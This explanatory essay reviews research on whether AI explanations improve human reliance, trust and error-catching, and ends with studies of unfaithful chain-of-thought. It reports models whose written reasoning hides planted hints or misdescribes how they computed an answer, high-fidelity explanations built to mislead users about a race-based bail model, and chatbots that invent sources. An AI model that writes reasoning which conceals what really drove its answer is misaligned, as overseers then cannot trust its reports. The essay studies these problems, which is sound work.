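The explanations raised accuracy a little, and removing the user would raise it a little more. But people often keep a human in charge to catch the AI's mistakes, and with explanations the users catch only one of the twenty mistakes, down from four. If each uncaught mistake does five times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection, the explanations increase total harm from 86 units (16 × 5 + 6) to 97 (19 × 5 + 2). *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls it arguably naive to think that people provide meaningful oversight when explanations merely induce blind trust.

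Something similar happens in real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance, but warns that the increase is not evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

One proposed sign of excessive reliance, listed among several criteria in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, is that people accept advice more often than the system is right. By that standard, users relied too much in both conditions, since they accepted 90 and 97 recommendations in 100 and the system was right on 80. But matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is a poor target. Someone who followed 80 recommendations chosen at random and rejected the rest would be right about 68 times in 100 (64 by following correct advice and 4 by rejecting wrong advice), while someone who followed them all would be right 80 times.

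### What would the user have answered alone?

The example does not show whether the AI misled anyone. When users accept a wrong recommendation, they may have abandoned a right answer, or they may have made the same mistake themselves. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They ignore the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest:

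relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the user corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the user kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Two groups of users could produce the same results without explanations (74 and 16) in very different ways. Assume that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with.

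| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, where the AI is right (80 cases) | 60 | 72 |
| Right alone, where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 4 |
| RAIR | 14 of 20, or 70% | 2 of 8, or 25% |
| RSR | 4 of 10, or 40% | 4 of 4, or 100% |

Group 1 gave up six right answers because of the AI's advice. Group 2 would have made all 16 of its mistakes without the AI, so the AI misled nobody there, but the group ignored most of its useful corrections. A developer would need to help Group 1 resist bad advice and give Group 2 a reason to accept good advice, but she cannot tell from the original figures which group she has.

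Schemmer and colleagues also propose a pass-or-fail test that does not need the first answer to each question. Reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone:

accuracy together > max(accuracy of the person alone, accuracy of the AI alone)

Both conditions in the example fail the test, because 78 and 79 are less than 80, however good the users are on their own. The test is clear but strict. If the AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate, and even a user who did this would fail.

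Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual way of counting errors leads to contradictions. The users without explanations accepted 16 wrong recommendations and rejected 6 right ones, which suggests that their main problem was relying on the AI too much. But they would have done better by always following it, which suggests that they relied on it too little.

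Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. They count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define the reliance level as the share of those in which she adopts the AI's answer. They then compare her with an ideally rational person who has the same information:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
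- The benchmark is what the rational person would achieve by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- Reliance loss is how much the rational person would lose if she had to follow the AI as often as the real user does.
- Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

This example uses Group 1's first answers and assumes they stay the same when explanations are added. These users disagree with the AI on 30 questions, and the AI is right on 20 of those. The baseline is 80. Someone who always knew whether the user or the AI was right would answer 90 questions correctly, missing only the 10 that both got wrong.

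| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when they disagree | 20 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Best possible score at that rate | 90 | 83 |
| Actual score | 78 | 79 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 7 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 4 |

Without explanations, the users followed the AI exactly as often as they should have, but in the wrong cases. With explanations, most of the shortfall came from following it too often. They rejected only three recommendations, which left less room for mistaken rejections, so the fall in discrimination loss does not mean that they got better at spotting errors. Their RAIR rose from 70 to 90 per cent while their RSR fell from 40 to 10, so they followed the AI in nine out of ten disagreements whether it was right or wrong.

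This calculation generously assumes that a rational person could always tell whether the AI was right. If nothing in the questions or the explanations showed this, her best option would be to follow the AI every time. The benchmark would then fall to 80, and the explanations would have moved the users closer to it. Researchers therefore have to show that the errors were detectable before they blame people for overreliance. Guo and colleagues estimate this from the data by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

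Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks of recording first answers. People may cling to an answer they have already given, and in many workplaces the AI's recommendation is on the screen from the start. An officer who has just written "refuse" may stick to it despite a score she would otherwise have accepted. Researchers could reduce this problem by having a separate group answer the same questions without the AI. That would show which questions people tend to get wrong alone, but not what any particular user would have answered.

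## What have experiments found about explanations, trust and reliance?

A bank may add explanations to its scoring model to increase its officers' trust in the model or to help them get better at telling right scores from wrong ones. Explanations can achieve one aim without the other.

### Do explanations raise trust?

On average, people trust explainable systems slightly more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4 per cent of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. It is weak by the scale they cite, on which weak correlations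 run from 0.1 to 0.3.

The average also hides a wide spread. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of the variation among the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They put the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie within

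0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095,

or between 0.01 and 0.38. In some settings, then, explainability and trust have almost nothing to do with each other, and in others they clearly go together.

A correlation cannot show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already like a system may say in a survey that it is easy to understand because they like it. It also cannot show that the trust was warranted. If officers come to trust a good model because of one vendor's explanations, and a bad model because of another's, both cases raise the correlation.

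There are also reasons to be cautious about the figure itself. Atf and Lewis searched for papers that mention both "explainability" and "trust", so they could easily have missed experiments that use the word "transparency" instead. Thirty of the 90 studies they reviewed assessed trust with methods such as interviews and observation, which do not normally yield a correlation.

Experiments provide better evidence about causes because the researchers decide who gets an explanation. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course who graded one another's work. A program adjusted the grades to correct for biased graders, and Kizilcec varied how much the students learned about the program. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they read an explanation of how the program made its adjustments. When they also received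 their own raw and adjusted grades, the explanation no longer prevented this loss of trust. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the grading about equally, whatever they read.

In that course, an explanation restored students' trust after a disappointing grade, but adding more information removed that gain. Kizilcec's experiment did not test whether the grades deserved to be trusted, though its result is often cited as a warning against telling users too much. A student who saw the raw grades may have found a good reason to doubt the adjustment, in which case his lower trust was an improvement.

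In *How Model Accuracy and Explanation Fidelity Influence User Trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied the accuracy of a program that flagged offensive tweets. Accuracy affected people's trust more than explanations did, and faithful explanations did not persuade them to trust a poor version of the program. This is encouraging, because trust that follows accuracy is warranted. But the result probably also depended on the task. Most people can judge for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, so they notice when the program gets one wrong, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn that a score was wrong.

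People's trust can also depend more on who built a system than on its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner of an app that showed residents of a district in Vienna their carbon footprints. The residents liked the detailed account of the calculation, but it hardly changed how they used the app. They trusted the app largely because researchers had built it rather than a company.

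Reviews of the field also find mixed evidence. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, examined 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics, 108 of them under transparency and explainability. Many assumed that explanations build trust. The experimental results in these papers did not make clear when explanations help or which kinds help whom, and most of the papers on explainability did not check whether users could fully understand the explanations. Visser and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed or inconclusive. This is roughly what one should expect if explanations sometimes reveal faults, are sometimes too hard to understand, and are sometimes given to people who already trust the system completely.

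### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even experts can get too much confidence from an explanation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools for explaining models, and then surveyed 197 more. The researchers had built common data problems, such as missing values and duplicate records, into the material. The tools should have helped the data scientists notice these problems, but many took the charts as a sign that the model was sound, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants used such tools professionally, so a loan officer who sees the same charts beside a score would probably do no better.

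In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations improve decisions. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. This setting was favourable because two equally good judges who make different mistakes can correct each other. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations gave no further improvement over displaying how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not these were right.

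One possible reason is that people don't think about the explanations. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who had to choose a substitute ingredient that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. These three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. The designs that reduced overreliance the most were also the ones people liked least. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from the designs, though they may need them less.

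Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments of this general kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only studies that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

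g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

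Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion and when to trust the AI's. An officer who knows her applicants well could benefit from the AI's help in the same way. But as models improve, people will be better than the AI at fewer tasks.

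Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less effort into them and more into questions such as how to divide work between people and AI. That is reasonable given the average result, but an average doesn't show that explanations never matter. The analysis grouped all kinds of explanation together, and the experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations work differently with different types of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

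People can also become much worse at catching the AI's errors while their performance barely changes, because accepting more correct advice makes up for accepting more wrong advice. A meta-analysis of performance cannot detect this.

### When checking is cheap enough

If people ignore explanations because reading them is hard work, explanations that save work should be better. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The theory is that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI, which would make overreliance a choice that is often sensible.

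A small example shows how the choice works. Suppose a participant earns 20 cents for picking the right one of two exits, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If she follows it blindly, she earns 16 cents on average. If she checks its answer and can then be certain, she earns 20. So a check is worth at most 4 cents of effort to her. More generally, an explanation pays off if

(1 − a) × V > e and e < t,

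where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *V* is the value of a right answer, *e* is the effort of checking with the explanation, and *t* is the effort of doing the task without it.

| Value of a right answer | Effort of using the explanation | Effort of solving the maze | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 6 cents | 10 cents | Follow the AI blindly |
| 20 cents | 3 cents | 10 cents | Check with the explanation |
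| 60 cents | 6 cents | 10 cents | Check with the explanation |
| 60 cents | 11 cents | 10 cents | Ignore the explanation and solve the maze |

The maze studies support this account. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. In the last study, Vasconcelos valued different explanations using a method from psychology that measures how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort. The studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, an effect many earlier experiments had failed to find.

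These results also show how favourable conditions have to be for explanations to help. If an explanation draws a route to the suggested exit, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most AI advice doesn't come with an explanation that is so easy to check. A loan officer who learns that late payments added 15 points to an applicant's risk still has to judge whether he will repay, so the explanation saves her little work.

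Fok and Weld's central claim in *In Search of Verifiability* is that an explanation helps people and AI do better together only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, a person can check an AI's solution to a maze by following the route it gives. An explanation of which inputs mattered most usually doesn't allow such a check, because a model can rely on sensible inputs and still reach the wrong answer.

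A useful explanation needs to be both conclusive enough and quick enough to check for the person who has to decide. Explanations that are quick to check often do verify the answer, but some have only one of these qualities. A coloured map over an X-ray takes a second to look at but may verify nothing, while a proof may verify an answer completely but take an hour to read, so busy people skip it.

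Verification can also be partial. Suppose an explanation attributes an applicant's high risk to three missed payments, and the officer sees that the payments belong to another customer with the same name. She has found an error with almost no effort. If the payments are the applicant's, she has ruled out one kind of mistake but has not confirmed that he will default. Fok and Weld's account explains why such explanations seldom help much, but a bank might still want them for the errors they reveal.

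The same reasoning applies to the obstacles that Buçinca and colleagues tested, which make it harder to follow the AI without thinking but leave the effort of checking unchanged. Such obstacles may be the only option when nobody can write an explanation that is easy to verify. However, they make people find the system more annoying, and a bank that measures success by its officers' satisfaction would probably remove them.

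### Explanations from language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" to mean the supporting details that come with an answer. These details give reasons to think the answer is right, but need not describe how the model arrived at it. They are closer than a list of input weights to what Fok and Weld recommend, because a reader can in principle check each stated fact.

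Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, and noticed that explanations, contradictions and links to sources affected how much the participants relied on it. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Kim and colleagues had prepared Theta's answers with commercial chatbots and made half of them wrong. An answer could come alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

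The last column of the table below is a calculation. It assumes that the model is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, and that people treat right and wrong answers just as they did in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy if the model were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
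| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Even without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a trial run had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible.

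In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree more with both right answers (by 11 points) and wrong ones (by about 5), though they do not report the difference between these increases as significant. People's accuracy rose a little overall. The increased agreement with both right and wrong answers repeats the main finding of Bansal and colleagues, with a newer kind of AI and a different kind of explanation. A smaller study of fact-checking by Si and colleagues, with 16 people in each condition, also found that explanations from language models increased reliance on wrong answers.

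Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right, 71 per cent wanted to ask one without an explanation or sources, compared with 28 per cent with an explanation. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65 to 28 per cent. The explanation harmed anyone who could have found the error by asking another question, and a count of how often people agreed with the answer doesn't measure that harm.

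Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. This fits the idea that people need a way to verify what they read. Participants also spent longer on a question when they had sources, yet 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but did not click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain part of this gap.

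The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues checked that they were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which popular AI search tools gave sources that did not support their statements, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented sources. Some participants said they took the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. If people do this, bad links could make matters worse.

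Whether to show explanations as well as sources depends on how often the model is right. People in the experiment did best with sources alone. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, they would do better with both, because explanations made people who had sources agree more with right answers, and most answers would then be right. A bank could still reasonably leave out explanations if accepting a wrong answer would cost it much more than rejecting a right one.

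Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it did not. Drawing attention to contradictions might help, but the comparison rests on three questions that may have differed in other ways. People also still accepted most of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, even though those explanations gave them enough information to see that the answers were wrong.

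### Longer answers and better-worded ones

Quick readers can take length as a sign of quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The questions came from a test of academic subjects and a trivia quiz, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

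With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal probabilities, which users did not see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they were a fairly good signal of when the models were likely to be wrong. The explanations mostly didn't convey that information.

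In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some answers gave no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident when explanations were longer, but no better at spotting errors. Their score for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase.

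This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Kizilcec, in which too much information erodes trust. But the extra information in his study showed a disappointed student the numbers behind his grade, whereas the extra sentences in a chatbot's answer are mostly arguments that the answer is right. The content of the extra text probably matters more than its length. The result also limits what one can conclude from Papenmeier and colleagues, because people may notice that a classifier is bad at recognising offensive tweets but are much less likely to notice a wrong answer about physics or law.

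Steyvers and colleagues found that people's ratings came closer to the model's real accuracy, and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, when the model's wording matched its internal confidence ("I am not sure" for a low probability, "I am sure" for a high one). They selected the matching cases from answers they had already collected instead of running a new experiment, so the size of the improvement needs confirmation. The result suggests that a short statement of uncertainty can improve calibration, which longer explanations did not do.

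Although matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's calibration, it did not make them more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, where they gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They could tell that the model might be wrong but did not know what was right. When they changed an answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. A warning is more useful to people who can check the answer another way, such as a loan officer who can ask for another payslip.

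### Explanations and gains over working alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who wrote the 2024 meta-analysis, published a new one in October 2026 that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, which gave them 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, as in the 2024 analysis, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself.

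The new analysis, unlike the old one, found that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. One possible reason is that users can learn something about the subject, such as the steps of a calculation, from a language model's explanation, whereas they learn mainly about the model from a chart of input weights.

The explanations may just have made people follow the AI more, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn. Suppose a person is right about 70 of 100 questions and the AI about 80. They disagree on 30, and the AI is right on 20 of those. If she sides with the AI in half the disagreements, chosen at random, she gains 10 right answers and loses 5, for a total of 75. If an explanation persuades her to side with it in nine out of ten, again at random, she gains 18 and loses 9, for a total of 79. Her improvement over working alone has almost doubled, but she is no better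 at recognising the AI's mistakes. The finding on explanations in *AutoAnalysis* concerns this kind of improvement, so it cannot show whether the explanations taught people something or only persuaded them to follow the AI. To find out, researchers need to compare people's scores with the AI's own, or record which of its answers people rejected.

There are other reasons to treat the finding as tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also warn that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can mean that disappointing results went unpublished. The agents' work also needs more checking. A second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of the agents' decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of their decisions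 about full papers, and found no errors in the numbers taken from 30 papers. The researchers did the human checks themselves, and these were equally small.

### Who took part, and for how long

Kim and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues both recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in studies. It is unclear how much this matters. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, while *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, gained less from AI than others did. Professionals may therefore benefit more than most experiments suggest. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread the charts despite their expertise.

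The participants also had little to lose. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 whether their answers were right or wrong, so participants had no financial reason to open a source. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, their agreement with Theta hardly counts as trust. If Vasconcelos is right that money affects overreliance, experiments with flat pay will tend to exaggerate it. But the effort of checking also matters. A loan officer risks far more than a participant does, but she has forty files to get through and might check just as little.

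In some studies, participants do not rely on the AI at all. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to imagine running a company and choosing a program to recognise handwritten digits. One program had scored 99 per cent on one measure of accuracy and 80 per cent on another, while the second had scored 95 and 90. The second is probably the better choice, because a large gap between the two measures can mean that a program has memorised its examples. Some participants also saw a visual explanation of how uncertain the programs were. We can learn from a study like this whether people understand the evidence, but little about how they would behave after a month of using the program they chose.

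Almost none of these experiments lasts as long as a month. In Kim and colleagues' study, people saw eight answers in about 15 minutes and could not reply to Theta. People may behave quite differently in a conversation. When the same researchers sat with people who were using ChatGPT, those people clicked on sources 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in the online experiment, although being observed may have made them more careful. Short experiments also cannot show whether, over months of use, officers would be more likely to learn where a model tends to fail and use its explanations to catch those errors, or to stop reading the explanations after the first hundred seemed fine.

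Studies are also hard to compare because they use different measures. Theta's explanations would count as a success if a study reported only accuracy, but as a failure if it reported only agreement with wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did not record what each participant would have answered without Theta, so some of the wrong answers may be mistakes participants would have made anyway.

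## What if the explanation does not show how the system really decided?

Theta's explanations gave people reasons to think an answer was right, but did not describe how a model had reached it. Such explanations cannot support intrinsic trust, which requires a person to understand the model's real reasoning and find that it matches her own ideas about how to do the task. She usually cannot tell from reading an explanation alone whether it describes the real reasoning.

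### Convincing people and describing the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Developers could achieve plausibility without faithfulness by training a text generator on loan officers' written explanations and attaching it to a scoring model. The generator would learn to write what a good officer writes, whatever the scoring model had done. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences, such as when a court must decide whether a bank refused someone a loan because of his ethnicity.

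*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats persuasion as the explainer's goal rather than a quality of the explanation, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A vendor that picks an explanation method by asking officers which one convinces them most is selecting for persuasion, even if it means no harm. Plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, although the sample was small and a language model judged the plausibility. But an officer cannot use a tendency across models to determine whether the explanation in front of her is faithful.

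Explanations computed after the fact have a further problem, because many of them only imitate the model's outputs. Researchers measure the imitation by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give the same result. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity is not enough. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value:

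model: answer yes if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: answer yes if x₁ ≥ 0

An explanation can match every output of a model and still name the wrong feature. For example, if everyone in one postcode belonged to one ethnic group and everyone in the next postcode to another, an explanation that mentioned only postcodes could perfectly match a model that used ethnicity.

### One model, four levels of trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often chose earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most often chose. They also built three high-fidelity explanations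 of the model.

Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | 97.3% | Left out | Left out | 70% |
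| Second explanation | 98.9% | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | 98.2% | Left out | Included | 88% |

The model was the same in every group, so its trustworthiness cannot have caused these differences. The students' comments suggest they looked mainly for race and gender. A warning that the explanations were only correlational did not prevent the effect.

Only about ten students saw each version, and they had nothing at stake, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to dismiss. When six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it, which is encouraging despite the very small sample.

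A fidelity of 98.2 per cent can also hide a serious fault. The researchers measured it on about 8,000 defendants, so the third explanation gave a different result from the model for roughly 144 of them. If those were mostly people whom the model called risky because of their race, the explanation would fail in the cases that mattered most to the students.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people should use models they can understand instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it reproduced the model completely, people could use it instead of the model. If an explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

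Unfaithful explanations can also make a model look worse than it is. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of it, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks this does not follow, because COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, the explanation led to unwarranted distrust over the use of race, though people could still object to the program's unequal effects.

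The other half of her argument is that readable models cost little in accuracy. For data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, she says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those entries, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

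1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73 per cent.

Readable models can even lead to better predictions. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of method changed accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more.

The first half of the argument is too strong, because a statement about a model can be true without reproducing the model. For example, "Surnames never affect the score" could be completely true of a network with a billion parameters.

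The main reply to Rudin is that complex models typically perform better and are therefore often preferable, a view Lakkaraju and Bastani hold even though they showed how badly explanations can mislead. Which side is right depends on the data. A loan application consists of meaningful figures, so a bank should at least try a readable model before it buys an opaque one. Language models are a much harder case. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed most of a language model's internal connections to make its computations easier to trace. Such a model would have to be far larger to perform as well as an ordinary one, which is not practical at present.

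### When a model writes out its reasoning

Language models seem to offer another solution, since many write out steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call models trained to write long ones reasoning models. Because the steps come before the answer and can affect it, they look more like the real process than an explanation added afterwards does.

Many researchers assume that a model's chain of thought describes its computation. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 217 based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. The overall count is approximate because a language model sorted the papers from extracts.

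Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step makes a difference to the answer.
- The answer depends on the written steps, and not on something else that they merely justify.
- The steps include every important factor.
- The steps follow the standards of good reasoning for the task.

The last condition is doubtful, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues themselves say that the condition is not strictly required.

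Models break the other conditions even in simple arithmetic. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. In another example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change, so a reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

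### Planting a hint

Researchers usually cannot trace a model's computations in this detail, so they test faithfulness by planting an influence they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning admits this:

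faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for wrong answers.

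Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a thorough-looking explanation is not a sign of faithfulness.

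In the largest test so far, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave similar hints to 12 models whose parameters are public. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to hints given in words. Two automatic judges assessed the reasoning in each case. One was Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for keywords and, if it found none, sent the case to a panel of three models.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by Sonnet's judgement | By keywords and panel | Difference in points |
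|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 23.3 |
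| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

These rates are mostly much higher than Chen and colleagues', but they depend heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with one judge and first with the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in one study and 74.8 per cent in the next. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A lead of a few points on such a test is therefore not a good reason to choose a model.

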